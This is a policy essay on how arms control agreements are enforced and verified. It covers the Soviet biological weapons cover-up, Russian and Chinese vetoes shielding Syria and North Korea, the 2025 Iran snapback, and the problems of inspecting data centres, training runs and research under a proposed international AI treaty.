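Anderson, Bell and Tretter (2023) argue in *The End of Inhibition?* that L is shrinking because states have more alternatives. On one index of national power, the American share of the world total fell from 15 to 13 percent between 1989 and 2016, while China's rose from 11 to 23 percent. Iran was selling more oil to China in 2022, under American sanctions, than in 2017 without them. American companies supplied 4 of the 33 foreign-built power reactors begun since 2000, while Chinese and Russian companies supplied 19. When the United States asked Vietnam in 2014 for a binding promise not to enrich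 uranium, it had to settle for a statement of intent because Japan and Russia were both willing to sell reactors with fewer conditions.

Partners can also use these alternatives as a threat. Ransom Miller (2026), in *Does the Security Assistance the US Provides Really Work?*, argues that military aid influences partners best when it has conditions. But American officials worry so much about Chinese, Russian or Iranian arms sales that partners can resist conditions by threatening to buy from a rival. Washington may give up some leverage by overestimating these threats. Changing an air force's main supplier, for example, takes years and leaves the partner short of spare parts in the meantime.

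Wider use of sanctions could speed up the search for alternatives, since every sanctioned country has a reason to find other buyers, banks and suppliers. The evidence for this is mostly indirect. Iran's oil sales show that sanctions are less effective when a large economy ignores them, but China might have bought the oil even if Washington had used sanctions less often elsewhere. Allies do not always help enforce sanctions. According to *Do US Military Deployments Reduce Sanctions Busting?*, countries that host large, long-term American deployments trade less with states under American sanctions, but only if they also have a formal defence pact with Washington.

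Some kinds of American leverage over treaty allies have probably weakened more than others. South Korea now exports reactors itself, so Washington could not repeat the threat over Kori with the same effect. But neither China nor Russia could replace American troops on the peninsula. In April 2023 the United States promised closer consultation on nuclear planning and more visible deployments, and South Korea reaffirmed that it would not build nuclear weapons. Anderson and colleagues see this as Washington having to offer more for the same restraint. South Korea still accepted the bargain, which suggests that it valued American protection more than a bomb of its own. If reactor sales and loans no longer give it leverage, though, Washington will have to rely more on threatening to withdraw that protection, which is the threat most likely to make an ally want the bomb.

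## When a great power breaks the rules or protects an ally that does

South Korea backed down because Washington could withhold a reactor loan and perhaps withdraw its troops. No government has comparable leverage over Russia or China, which each have a nuclear arsenal, an arms industry and a Security Council veto. Either can break the rules, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons, or shield an ally from penalties with its veto, votes or aid. Other governments usually have to persuade a great power to comply, but they may be able to punish a shielded ally if it is weak enough and they can get around its patron's protection.

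### Pasechnik's defection

The Soviet Union helped write the Biological Weapons Convention and began cheating on it almost at once. In late 1971, a few months before the treaty was signed, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the Soviet weapons program, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014). Britain had proposed on-site inspections, but the American and Soviet negotiators left them out of the treaty. The Soviet program grew to 40 or 50 facilities and could have started making thousands of tons of agents within a year of being ordered to. Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization, did much of the research.

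Western governments had suspected a Soviet biological weapons program since a 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk. From 1984, Washington reported to Congress every year that the Soviet Union was violating the Biological Weapons Convention (Dybvik 1992, *Russia Commits to End Biological Weapons Program*). Much better evidence came in late October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described work on genetically engineered pathogens.

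President George H. W. Bush met the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, at Malta about five weeks later and did not mention it. On 14 May 1990, the American and British ambassadors in Moscow privately delivered a joint protest. Kremlin papers published in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) show that the next day the Politburo member in charge of military industry sent Gorbachev a misleading account of the program. That week Secretary of State James Baker handed a paper on the subject to the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, in a limousine with only their interpreters present.

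Bush raised the Soviet biological weapons program with Gorbachev at Camp David on 2 June, and Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher raised it six days later. According to Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2011), Gorbachev told her that Soviet facilities worked in this field, "but not quite in this direction". Shevardnadze's colleagues drafted talking points for him to use with Baker in August, which included the line "We have no biological weapons." Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen Western approaches between May 1990 and July 1991, none of which ended the program.

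In January 1991 an American and British team visited four Biopreparat institutes. Kelly (2002), a British microbiologist who took part, describes the visits in *The Trilateral Agreement*. Long negotiations over the terms had given the Soviet hosts time to clean up. At Obolensk they closed the plague laboratories to the team, citing quarantine. At Koltsovo technical staff admitted to research on smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted them. At Pasechnik's old institute the team saw milling machines, which the hosts said were for grinding salt.

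### The Trilateral Statement

Boris Yeltsin, who led Russia after the Soviet collapse, admitted the program under American pressure in early 1992 and banned it by decree that April. New information from defectors suggested that it had continued. After another joint protest in August, officials from the three countries met in Moscow. There, the Los Angeles Times (1992) reported, Russia's deputy foreign minister said that the illegal work had gone on until March 1992, 17 years after the convention took effect.

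The agreement they announced on 14 September, known as the Trilateral Statement, looked generous on non-military sites. According to the State Department's *US, UK, Russia to Extend Cooperation in BW Control* (1992), Russia would accept visits to any non-military biological site at any time, with unrestricted access, sampling and interviews, and comparable visits to American and British sites would follow. For military sites, the three governments agreed only to set up a working group on reciprocal visits. This left the most important access for later bargaining, because the core of the program was military.

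According to Kelly, the process then gradually weakened. Yeltsin ordered an inquiry into Pasechnik's old institute, but when it met in November 1992, the American and British observers asked the questions while the Russian investigators watched. The inquiry found nothing wrong. In October 1993 and January 1994, Western teams visited four sites, including Obolensk for a second time. Russia defined a site by its legal owner rather than its location, so the visitors could not enter a neighboring plant unless they gave up another site on their list. At three of the four sites, they still found signs of a weapons program, such as aerosol test chambers and space for filling weapons.

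Because the inspections were reciprocal, Russian inspectors visited two sites in the United States belonging to the drug company Pfizer in February 1994. Pfizer was so worried about its trade secrets that it let them in only after Vice President Al Gore personally intervened. Kelly thinks the industry's anger contributed to the American rejection, in 2001, of a draft inspection protocol for the whole convention, so the attempt to check one violator may have helped prevent wider inspections.

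The United States and Britain described their own past programs in 1994, but Russia's account fell well short of what they expected. The talks petered out the next year. In April 1996, Russia's foreign minister, Yevgeny Primakov, sent a final letter, which his American counterpart never answered. Leitenberg blames the Russian negotiators for the talks' failure, while Kelly blames a loss of resolve on all sides. The unanswered letter suggests that Washington was partly responsible. Russia's three main military laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg wrote in 2014.

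Western funding secured more access than protests did. According to Leitenberg, Western programs that paid to convert civilian facilities to peaceful work gained regular access to Biopreparat's sites. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* notes that Russia later resumed denying that there had ever been an offensive program.

### How far the wish to protect reformers explains the restraint

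American and British leaders wanted Gorbachev, and then Yeltsin, to survive. Hoffman said in a talk that the program stayed off the agenda at Malta for political reasons (Wilson Center, *Book Discussion*, 2009). *Germs*, by Judith Miller, Stephen Engelberg and William Broad, gives more direct evidence. It recounts that British officials considered putting Pasechnik on television, which horrified Robert Gates, Bush's deputy national security adviser, because it might humiliate Gorbachev and hamper his reforms. The passage appears in *White House aided Moscow in hiding germ war program* (2014), a partisan blog post that draws much wilder conclusions from it.

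The discretion continued after Gorbachev left office. The Spectator (1993) was the first British publication to name Pasechnik, in January 1993, more than three years after he defected. That month, the British government told Parliament it would not publish its letters to Moscow, as Hansard (1993) records.

The wish to protect reformers explains the secrecy well, but it explains the failure to stop the program less well, since Bush and Thatcher kept raising the matter while Gorbachev was at his weakest. Most penalties available to them would also have hurt them. V in the earlier inequality was enormous, because the two superpowers were negotiating over the future of Germany, and their summit in June 1990 produced about fifteen agreements, including one to destroy 80 percent of their chemical weapons, according to the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media.

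The chance that punishment would work, p, was probably small, because the leaders being pressed did not fully control the program. Gorbachev's closest aide told Hoffman that the military had promised to shut it down and never did. But Leitenberg writes that Politburo documents prove Gorbachev knew about the program while denying it to Western leaders, although his officers lied to him as well. In 1992 American officials suspected that the military was hiding parts of it from Yeltsin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Concerned as Russia Balks on Germ Vow*. Nobody tried public pressure while Gorbachev was in power. It might have weakened the only people in Moscow willing to close the program, or it might have helped them against the generals.

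The restraint of the mid-1990s is harder to defend than the silence at Malta, because by then Germany had reunited, the Soviet Union was gone and Russia needed Western money. President Clinton appealed to Yeltsin repeatedly, but Kelly writes that the subject competed with other Russian issues that seemed more likely to be resolved. Washington did tie money to compliance, but when the George W. Bush administration declined in April 2002 to certify that Russia was complying, the decision hampered an American program for securing Russia's own weapons, as Rissanen notes in the same yearbook as Kelly.

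### China's help for Pakistan

China was both Pakistan's patron and a supplier of its weapons technology. It had fought India in 1962 and wanted Pakistan as a counterweight. American analysts had noticed China's help by 1983, and A.Q. Khan later wrote that it included a bomb design and 50 kg of highly enriched uranium, roughly enough for two bombs. China denies helping Pakistan to build weapons, but the bomb design that Libya bought from Khan's network and surrendered in 2004 included pages in Chinese.

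This went well beyond toleration, but it did not break the NPT, which China did not join until 1992. After China joined, a Chinese state company sold about 5,000 ring magnets, a centrifuge part, to Khan's unsafeguarded laboratory. The United States held up export credits for a few months and considered sanctions, but in May 1996 it settled for a Chinese promise not to help unsafeguarded facilities.

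A reward may have done more than the threat. The United States and China signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1985, but it was not implemented until Clinton allowed it in 1998. By then China had also promised not to start new nuclear projects in Iran. Beijing had its own reasons to become more careful, so the agreement does not fully explain the change.

### Vetoes for Syria and North Korea

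In August 2015 the Security Council set up a joint team with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the inspectorate of the Chemical Weapons Convention, to identify who was using chemical weapons in Syria's civil war. Russia, the main ally of President Bashar al-Assad, voted for it. The team blamed Assad's government for three chlorine attacks and the Islamic State group for two with mustard agent. On 26 October 2017 it also blamed the government for the sarin attack that killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun that April.

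Russia had vetoed an extension of the team's mandate two days before that report. It vetoed two more drafts on 16 and 17 November, the second of which would have given the team only another 30 days, and the inquiry ended. Russian diplomats objected that the investigators had never visited Khan Shaykhun. That was true; the investigators had thought it too dangerous. The objection was a reason to doubt one finding or ask for more work, but a poor reason to abolish the only body with a Security Council mandate to say who was responsible.

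Russia also protected North Korea on 28 March 2024, when it vetoed the renewal of the panel of experts that had monitored UN sanctions on the country since 2009. Thirteen Security Council members voted to keep the panel, and China abstained. The sanctions have no expiry date and stayed in force, but the Council lost the panel's independent reporting on who was breaking them.

Russia was protecting itself as well as a partner. North Korea was supplying it with shells and missiles for the war in Ukraine, in breach of sanctions that Russia had voted for, and the panel had begun to look into the trade. A patron that relies on its ally's banned exports benefits from the violation, so other governments will find it harder to bargain for its cooperation.

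### Naming perpetrators without the Council

After the vetoes over Syria, Western governments took the question of blame to the OPCW, where no country has a veto. If its members cannot reach consensus on a substantive matter, they decide it by a two-thirds majority of those voting. In June 2018 they voted 82 to 24 to let the organization identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. Russia argued that this usurped the Security Council's role.

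In three reports issued between 2020 and 2023, the OPCW's new team blamed the Syrian air force for five attacks, including one in Douma that killed 43 people. In April 2021 the members voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's right to vote and hold office in the organization. Russia and China voted against the suspension and did not accept the findings.

The heaviest penalty Assad's government received through the OPCW for gassing civilians was the loss of Syria's vote in The Hague, a small punishment for the crime. Russia could stop the Security Council from punishing Syria, but it could not stop investigators from documenting the attacks. Their findings still have some use now that Assad is gone. The OPCW shares evidence with a UN body that prepares criminal cases, and the government that replaced Assad in December 2024 has let inspectors back in.

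### A monitoring team outside the UN

In October 2024, eleven governments, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, announced the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to replace the North Korea panel. Its first report, in May 2025, covered military cooperation between North Korea and Russia, which was probably why the old panel had lost its mandate. The report found that North Korea had sent Russia more than 11,000 troops and up to nine million rounds of artillery and rocket ammunition in 2024.

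The new team can write more freely than the old panel, whose Russian and Chinese experts could dilute or delay its reports. But the team has less authority, because its members are all American allies or close partners, and a government that dislikes a finding can call it partisan. The Council had told all UN members to cooperate with the panel, but governments outside the team's eleven members don't have to answer its questions. Russia and China do not take part, and Russia has not stopped the trade.

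### The snapback on Iran

The snapback is the only one of these designs that dealt with the veto inside the Security Council. Resolution 2231, which endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, lifted the UN's earlier sanctions and set out how they could return:

1. Any participant in the deal tells the Council that it believes Iran has committed "significant non-performance". The participant does not have to prove this, and the Council does not vote on it.
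2. A period of 30 days begins. If no member proposes a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted within the first ten days, the Council's president must propose one.
3. The Council votes on that resolution. Like any other, it needs nine votes out of fifteen and no vote against from a permanent member.
4. If the Council has not adopted it by the end of the 30 days, the old sanctions return automatically.

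In the third step, the Council votes on whether to continue sanctions relief, so any permanent member can bring the sanctions back with its veto. Usually the Council votes on whether to impose sanctions, which lets a permanent member use its veto to protect a violator. Russia and China could vote to continue the relief for Iran, but they could not veto the return of sanctions.

France, Germany and the United Kingdom gave notice on 28 August 2025, according to the draft resolution that the Jewish Virtual Library reproduces. They offered to extend the deadline if Iran restored cooperation with inspectors, dealt with concerns about its enriched uranium and returned to serious talks. Iran signed an agreement with the IAEA on 9 September, so the threat may have had some effect, but the Europeans did not get the access to the uranium that they wanted.

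The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* records that the resolution got 4 votes on 19 September, from Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia, with 9 against and 2 abstentions. Britain, France and the United States voted against it, but their vetoes made no difference because the draft fell well short of the nine votes it needed. A week later Russia and China proposed a six-month delay and lost by the same margin. The sanctions returned on the evening of 27 September. They include an arms embargo, restrictions on ballistic missiles and a ban on nuclear technology transfers, according to Massoud (2025), in *UN Security Council votes to reimpose 'snapback' sanctions on Iran*.

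The snapback procedure worked as designed, but Russia and China did not accept the result. After the second vote, the Russian representative said, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback," according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. China argued that the United States had caused the crisis by leaving the deal in 2018, which left Iran no choice but to reduce its own compliance. This is a serious complaint about fairness, because a state cannot block the procedure by showing that another party broke the deal first. But it does not show that the Europeans misused the rule, which requires only that a participant give notification.

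The procedure depends heavily on other governments recognizing it, as an earlier attempt shows. In 2020 the United States tried to trigger the snapback, two years after leaving the deal. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members objected that it was no longer a participant. Washington declared the sanctions restored anyway, and almost everyone ignored the declaration. In 2025 the two sides were much closer in influence, if not in votes. The European Union restored its own sanctions, while two permanent members treated the UN sanctions as void.

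Russia and China's refusal to comply with the restored UN sanctions matters most for the arms embargo, because they are the countries most likely to sell Iran advanced weapons. It matters less for oil, because the sanctions never banned Iranian oil sales and China can keep buying without violating them. Russia and China can also obstruct the committee that would oversee the sanctions, because it works by consensus. Iran did not reopen its bombed sites to inspectors.

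Russia and China accepted this snapback procedure in 2015 as part of a deal they wanted, after voting for sanctions on Iran several times in the previous decade. By 2025 Russia had used Iranian drones in Ukraine and would hardly have agreed to the procedure again. Ways around a veto therefore need to be agreed before a great power knows which ally it will want to protect. The snapback could restore only sanctions the Council had already agreed, so any new sanctions on Iran can still be vetoed.

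## Dual-use research and what inspectors could see

Getting round a veto helps only if inspectors have a violation to report. In South Korea, inspectors found plutonium particles left by an experiment fifteen years earlier. Violations of an AI agreement would leave much less physical evidence, and the chips, code and researchers involved might be devoted mostly to ordinary work. Inspectors would have to separate the forbidden work from the rest, and the government they were inspecting would worry about what else they saw.

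### Distinguishability and integration

Almost all military technology has a civilian counterpart, so classifying a technology as "dual-use" does little to show whether states can control it. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) replaces the label with two properties that can vary independently.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, how states make and deploy it, and how quickly they can convert a civilian version to military use. A battleship has heavy guns and armour that a cargo ship lacks, but a fermenter looks the same whether it is making vaccines or growing anthrax. When distinguishability is low, inspectors need much closer access to detect cheating.

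Integration, meaning how widely a state's armed forces and economy use a technology, determines how much an inspection may reveal. Suppose a treaty banned armed drones and inspectors visited a factory that made civilian ones. They might also learn the weak points of other military drones, how many drones the country could build in a war, and the trade secrets behind its commercial models.

When a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, cheating is hard to detect. Inspections are also risky to accept if the technology is deeply integrated into a state's military and civilian economy. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" because any inspection close enough to catch a violation would reveal more than states will tolerate.

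The study tested the idea on 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons. Some changed so much over time that they count as more than one case, which brings the total to 29.

| Technology | Expected difficulty | Cases | Typical results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish, narrow use | Little | 2 | Limits on long-range missiles from the 1970s; the 1967 ban on nuclear weapons in orbit |
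| Hard to distinguish, narrow use | States need close inspection but can accept it | 6 | The NPT; the Chemical Weapons Convention |
| Easy to distinguish, wide use | States must protect other secrets | 16 | The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930, which had no inspections |
| Hard to distinguish, wide use | Severe | 5 | No limits on cyber weapons or modern drones; a biological weapons treaty without inspections |

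The best evidence comes from technologies whose military and civilian versions became easier to tell apart. In 1964 the superpowers discussed freezing their numbers of long-range missiles. Soviet space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites as the missiles, so Washington wanted to inspect both, and Moscow refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos and the space rockets had become larger and visibly different. Washington stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits. Spy satellites had also improved by then, but American intelligence reports attributed the easier identification to differences between the missiles and the space rockets.

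By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Armies and businesses had also come to rely on satellites for many purposes. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. The Soviets wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans could not find a way to prove that the shuttle was harmless. Bad relations cannot fully explain the failures, because the superpowers signed a missile treaty with very intrusive inspections in 1987, the year the last round of talks began.

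### Nuclear technology and biology

Civilian and military nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, as enrichment shows, but nuclear technology has few uses, and nuclear sites are usually separate from the rest of a country's military and industry. An inspector at a reactor therefore learns almost nothing about the country's tanks or aircraft. When West German officials discussed the NPT with Washington in 1967, they worried that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear industrial secrets, but they did not mention any wider military risk. They also saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that they were not building a bomb.

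Military biology is just as hard to distinguish from civilian biology, but since the rise of genetic engineering, biology has spread through medicine, farming and industry. Inspectors looking for weapons would have to enter commercial laboratories full of valuable secrets. The Russian visits of 1994, for example, angered Pfizer. The Biological Weapons Convention exists because the United States thought in 1972 that nobody would gain much by cheating, but it seriously misjudged the Soviet Union.

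The biological case also exposes a weakness in the coding. Vaynman and Volpe score chemical weapons and modern biological weapons the same way, as hard to distinguish, with narrow military use and wide civilian use. Yet they place chemicals among the technologies that states can inspect and biology in the dead zone. They argue that by the 1990s the chemical industry was mature, already regulated and left with few secrets, while biotechnology companies were still making discoveries and fought hard against inspection. This is plausible, but they had to study the negotiations to decide which score mattered more, and the scores were supposed to explain those negotiations.

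The rest of the coding also involves a lot of judgment. Each property is coded as either high or low. Only two cases fall in the most favourable group, and one of them, the early space age, lasted 13 years. Vaynman and Volpe claim only that technology makes agreement easier or harder, other things being equal, and the evidence supports that more modest claim well.

### Where AI fits

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone. They think any sign of military use will be deep in a system's code, and that AI will be part of so many weapons and products that states will refuse to open it to inspectors. They suggest limiting how governments use AI instead of what AI they possess, although other states could then respond only after the damage was done. But inspectors would be looking at data centres, training runs, algorithms and researchers, and each presents a different problem.

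Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, think that a data centre with 100,000 advanced chips is hard to hide because of its size and power use, and that intelligence agencies could probably also find one with 10,000. Scher and colleagues are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips, and think clusters of fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. Finding a data centre does not show what it is used for, though, and the same building may serve a bank, a laboratory and an army.

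In their appendix, Vaynman and Volpe rate semiconductors and high-performance computers as widely used and their military uses as hard to distinguish from civilian ones. They left both technologies out of the main study because neither is a weapon and states had little reason to limit them. The lack of past agreements on computing is therefore weak evidence that such an agreement is impossible.

Training runs are somewhat easier to identify. With the methods of 2025, training a large model requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished one, so inspectors may be able to tell the two apart. But they could not easily tell a military training run from a civilian one, since an army can adapt a general-purpose model later. Close monitoring could reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its chips and how a leading company organises its work.

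Algorithms fit the dead zone best. A new training method may be a few lines of code or an idea in someone's head, and it may be useful to almost everyone who builds AI. The people who develop such methods are easier to find. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and that probably hundreds of people are critical to the most advanced models. But questioning a researcher about one project could expose many others the researcher knows about, including secret ones.

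An agreement that limits all large training runs can avoid part of this problem, because inspectors need to measure only a run's size and not determine whether its purpose is military. However, the limit also stops harmless civilian models. The NPT instead allows civilian enrichment, so inspectors have had to check what the enrichment is used for.

### What the MIRI draft would limit

A draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would limit both civilian and military AI training. It aims to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task, which they believe could cause human extinction. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states and would at first be the only members of an Executive Council. A technical body under the council would coordinate inspections. Scher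 and colleagues accept that governments are not yet willing to sign the agreement.

The draft sets two main compute thresholds:

- **Up to 10^22 FLOP.** Developers can train models without permission.
- **Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP.** Developers must report the run in advance and open their code and data to supervised review. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing, after checking that it uses only methods on an approved list.
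- **Above 10^24 FLOP.** Training is illegal, though the technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

People could keep using models trained before the agreement, but could not give them more than 10^23 FLOP of further training. These limits are strict, given that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and 50 to 100 models had already passed 10^24 by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody can reliably predict how much training would make a model dangerous.

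The draft also limits who can hold chips without supervision. Within 120 days, governments would have to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, into a declared site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would register the location, type and number of the chips, with serial numbers where available, and update the register at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and approval. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory, which is feasible because only a few companies can make the most advanced ones.

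The limit of 16 fits the training thresholds. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations a second, so 16 of them running at half capacity perform about 1.6 × 10^16. At that rate they reach the reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP in a week but need two years to reach the ban threshold of 10^24. A small unregistered cluster could therefore easily carry out a run that its owner should have reported, but a banned run would be slow. The limit would be less effective if people learned to combine many small clusters, so the draft also restricts research on how to do that.

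Under the draft, a government that suspected a hidden site could request a challenge inspection, and the inspected country would have to give access within 24 hours. But the Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States or China, the two most important parties, could block an inspection of its own territory or a partner's. A refusal would look suspicious, and both countries could still use their own intelligence agencies. Even so, either could veto the search for evidence, whereas Russia's veto on Syria could not stop the chemical weapons inspectorate from investigating.

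### Why research is hardest to police

A limit on computation becomes less effective if researchers keep finding ways to train the same model with less of it, so the draft also restricts research. The restrictions cover methods that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as better AI chips. The technical body would decide which of this work governments had to monitor and which they had to ban. Nobody could fund, teach or publish banned research. Work on a particular use, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal as long as it did not advance AI's general abilities.

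That exception would be very hard to apply. Suppose researchers at a hospital find a way to train a model that summarises patients' records with a tenth of the usual compute. If their method works for language models in general, it could also reduce a banned run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP to 5 × 10^23, which is below the limit. The researchers may have no interest in superintelligence, and their paper may discuss only hospital budgets, so an inspector could not judge the method's effect from its purpose. The inspector might not know whether the method would work on a much larger model without trying it, and trying it could itself be banned research.

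Inspecting research can also spread it. Someone who studies a centrifuge still needs special materials and years of work to build one. But an inspector who understands a new AI training method can describe it to colleagues the same day, and they may be able to use it on chips they already have.

Scher and colleagues cite the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produces it. American courts have never settled whether this is constitutional, because the government sued a magazine in 1979 over an article on the hydrogen bomb but then dropped the case. The Act is also a limited precedent for AI, because a paper on bomb design has few civilian readers, while a paper on cheaper training would interest almost every company that uses AI. A closer precedent may be the Asilomar conference of 1975,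 where biologists agreed to avoid certain dangerous genetic experiments. But they did so voluntarily, and many AI researchers do not share MIRI's fears.

The draft proposes checking compliance by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing American and Chinese auditors in high-risk organisations. It would also protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. These methods should work better against large projects. If each participant independently had a 1 percent chance of reporting a violation, a 10-person project would have about a 10 percent chance of being exposed, and a 500-person project would have more than a 99 percent chance.

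History suggests that the real chance of any one person exposing a secret program can be far lower. The Soviet biological program was huge, yet it ran for almost two decades before Pasechnik defected. Scher and colleagues also concede that a few researchers with ordinary computers might escape notice if they worked on AI that needed little computing power.

### Ways to check a data centre

Inspectors at a data centre must confirm that its chips did the work the operator declared and nothing else. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper based partly on 18 expert interviews, proposes six largely independent ways of doing this. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 hardware mechanisms by how close they are to use.

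| Method | What it observes | What else it could reveal | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' records | Chips used, hours, power and network traffic | Customers and the scale of their work | Available now, but misses privately run chips |
| Power and heat measurements | How much energy a site uses | Its capacity and busy periods | Available now, but cannot separate AI from other heavy computing |
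| Software that classifies activity | Patterns typical of training | The timing of a company's projects | Works with cooperative operators; untested against deception |
| Security features and meters in chips | Operations performed, or logs of the work | Potentially almost everything the chip does | Needs research and probably new chips |
| Devices on the network | Data passing between chips | Code, training data or model weights | Needs research, but could fit existing chips |
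| Repeating a sample of declared work | Whether the results match | The developer's model and data | Needs research and a computer both sides trust |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | What staff know | Unrelated commercial or military secrets | Available soonest; success depends on staff |
| National intelligence | Whatever agencies can collect | Potentially anything | In use, but other states cannot easily check the findings |

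The methods closest to use reveal the least about what the chips are doing. Software has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model, according to Ansari, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator trying to fool it. Nobody has published error rates for detecting training from power use either. Meters inside chips would be much more informative, but Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become common enough.

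Inspectors could check declared computing work by combining methods that support each other. The operator would list every job and keep records of it. Inspectors would choose a few jobs, rerun parts of them on a trusted computer and compare the results. They would also use sensors to estimate how much computing the whole site did, and ask about any that the declared jobs did not account for.

A banned run is hard to detect when the legal limit is low and the site is large. At the rate used above, 100,000 H100s perform about 10^20 operations a second, or 2.6 × 10^26 in a month. A run of 10^24 FLOP, the threshold for the MIRI draft's ban, is about 0.4 percent of that monthly total, so sensors with an error of 1 percent could miss two such runs a month. Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem at large reprocessing plants. At a plant that separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, an error of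 1 percent is 80 kg, ten times the amount the IAEA uses as its yardstick for one bomb.

The same 100,000 chips could also, in principle, complete 10^24 operations in less than three hours, long before a challenge inspection began. Timely detection at such a site would require continuous monitoring or physical limits on the equipment, and the MIRI draft allows for both. Inspectors could, for example, insist on slow connections between chips, which would let the chips run existing models but make large-scale training impractical. If inspectors could not confirm what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

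Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but say a determined state could probably get around the chip and network methods until researchers make substantial progress. Ansari is more pessimistic about timing because the mechanisms a treaty most needs are the least developed. He thinks inspectors should aim for equipment that shows tampering, as IAEA seals do, because nobody can make a chip that a government could never break into.

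The value of several methods depends on whether they fail independently. Three fully independent methods that each miss half of all violations would together miss only one in eight, but they would miss half if they all failed for the same reason. Whistleblowing, interviews and much intelligence work all depend on someone inside the project talking, whether willingly or carelessly, so a state that can keep its staff silent may defeat all of them at once. Baker and colleagues' devices would therefore add more than another program for informants.

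None of these methods shows whether a model is dangerous. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) contrasts this with nuclear inspection, which relies on physical measurements that experts on both sides can check. Under the 1987 missile treaty, for instance, inspectors could tell a banned Soviet SS-20 from a permitted SS-25 by the neutrons its warheads gave off. Researchers have no comparable test for whether an AI system will cause harm. A limit on computation is easier to check because inspectors don't have to judge whether a system is harmful, but a training run within the limit can still produce a dangerous model.

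### Daley's feedback loop

Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that better technology can make an agreement harder. He imagines the United States and China agreeing to tell each other in advance about large training runs, without limiting them. The records that prove compliance could also reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, how reliable a country's chips are and how quickly it could expand its computing in a crisis. A rival could keep the data and analyse them years later with better AI.

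In Daley's account, fear of spying makes a government restrict access, which leaves the other side less certain that the government is complying. Opponents of the agreement use that uncertainty to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. He takes the last step from the history of nuclear test bans. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Science could not settle the difference, because each number reflected how much risk a government would accept. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests, the ones that needed inspection.

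Better monitoring can prevent an agreement if it makes the inspected state allow less access than inspectors need. Suppose that, on a scale of access from 0 to 10, the inspecting state needs at least 5 and the inspected state will allow at most 6, so they can agree. Better analysis then lets inspectors learn more from the same access, and the minimum they need falls to 3. But it also exposes more secrets at any level of access, so the inspected state lowers its maximum. They can still agree if the maximum falls to 4, but not if it falls to 2.

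Daley does not show which outcome is more likely. The precedents from biology and chemistry conflict, since the drug industry helped defeat inspections and the chemical industry came to accept them. AI companies look more like the drug companies, because their methods are new, valuable and secret. But some of the information Daley worries about is already available, since satellites can show data centres being built and measure their heat. A government should therefore count only the additional secrets that an agreement would reveal. That additional loss could still be large, because a few verified figures might help a rival interpret its satellite pictures of other sites, including military ones.

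His loop also matters only if both governments want a deal. If one expects a lead in AI to give it a lasting advantage, it has good reason to refuse even perfectly confidential monitoring.

### Limiting what inspectors learn

Daley's remedy, which he calls filterability, is for monitoring to separate the answer about compliance from all other information, and to let the inspected state check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Baker and colleagues' proposals would partly achieve this. A trusted computer could examine a developer's code and data in a sealed room and report only whether a run matched its declaration. Cryptographers can also sometimes prove that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it.

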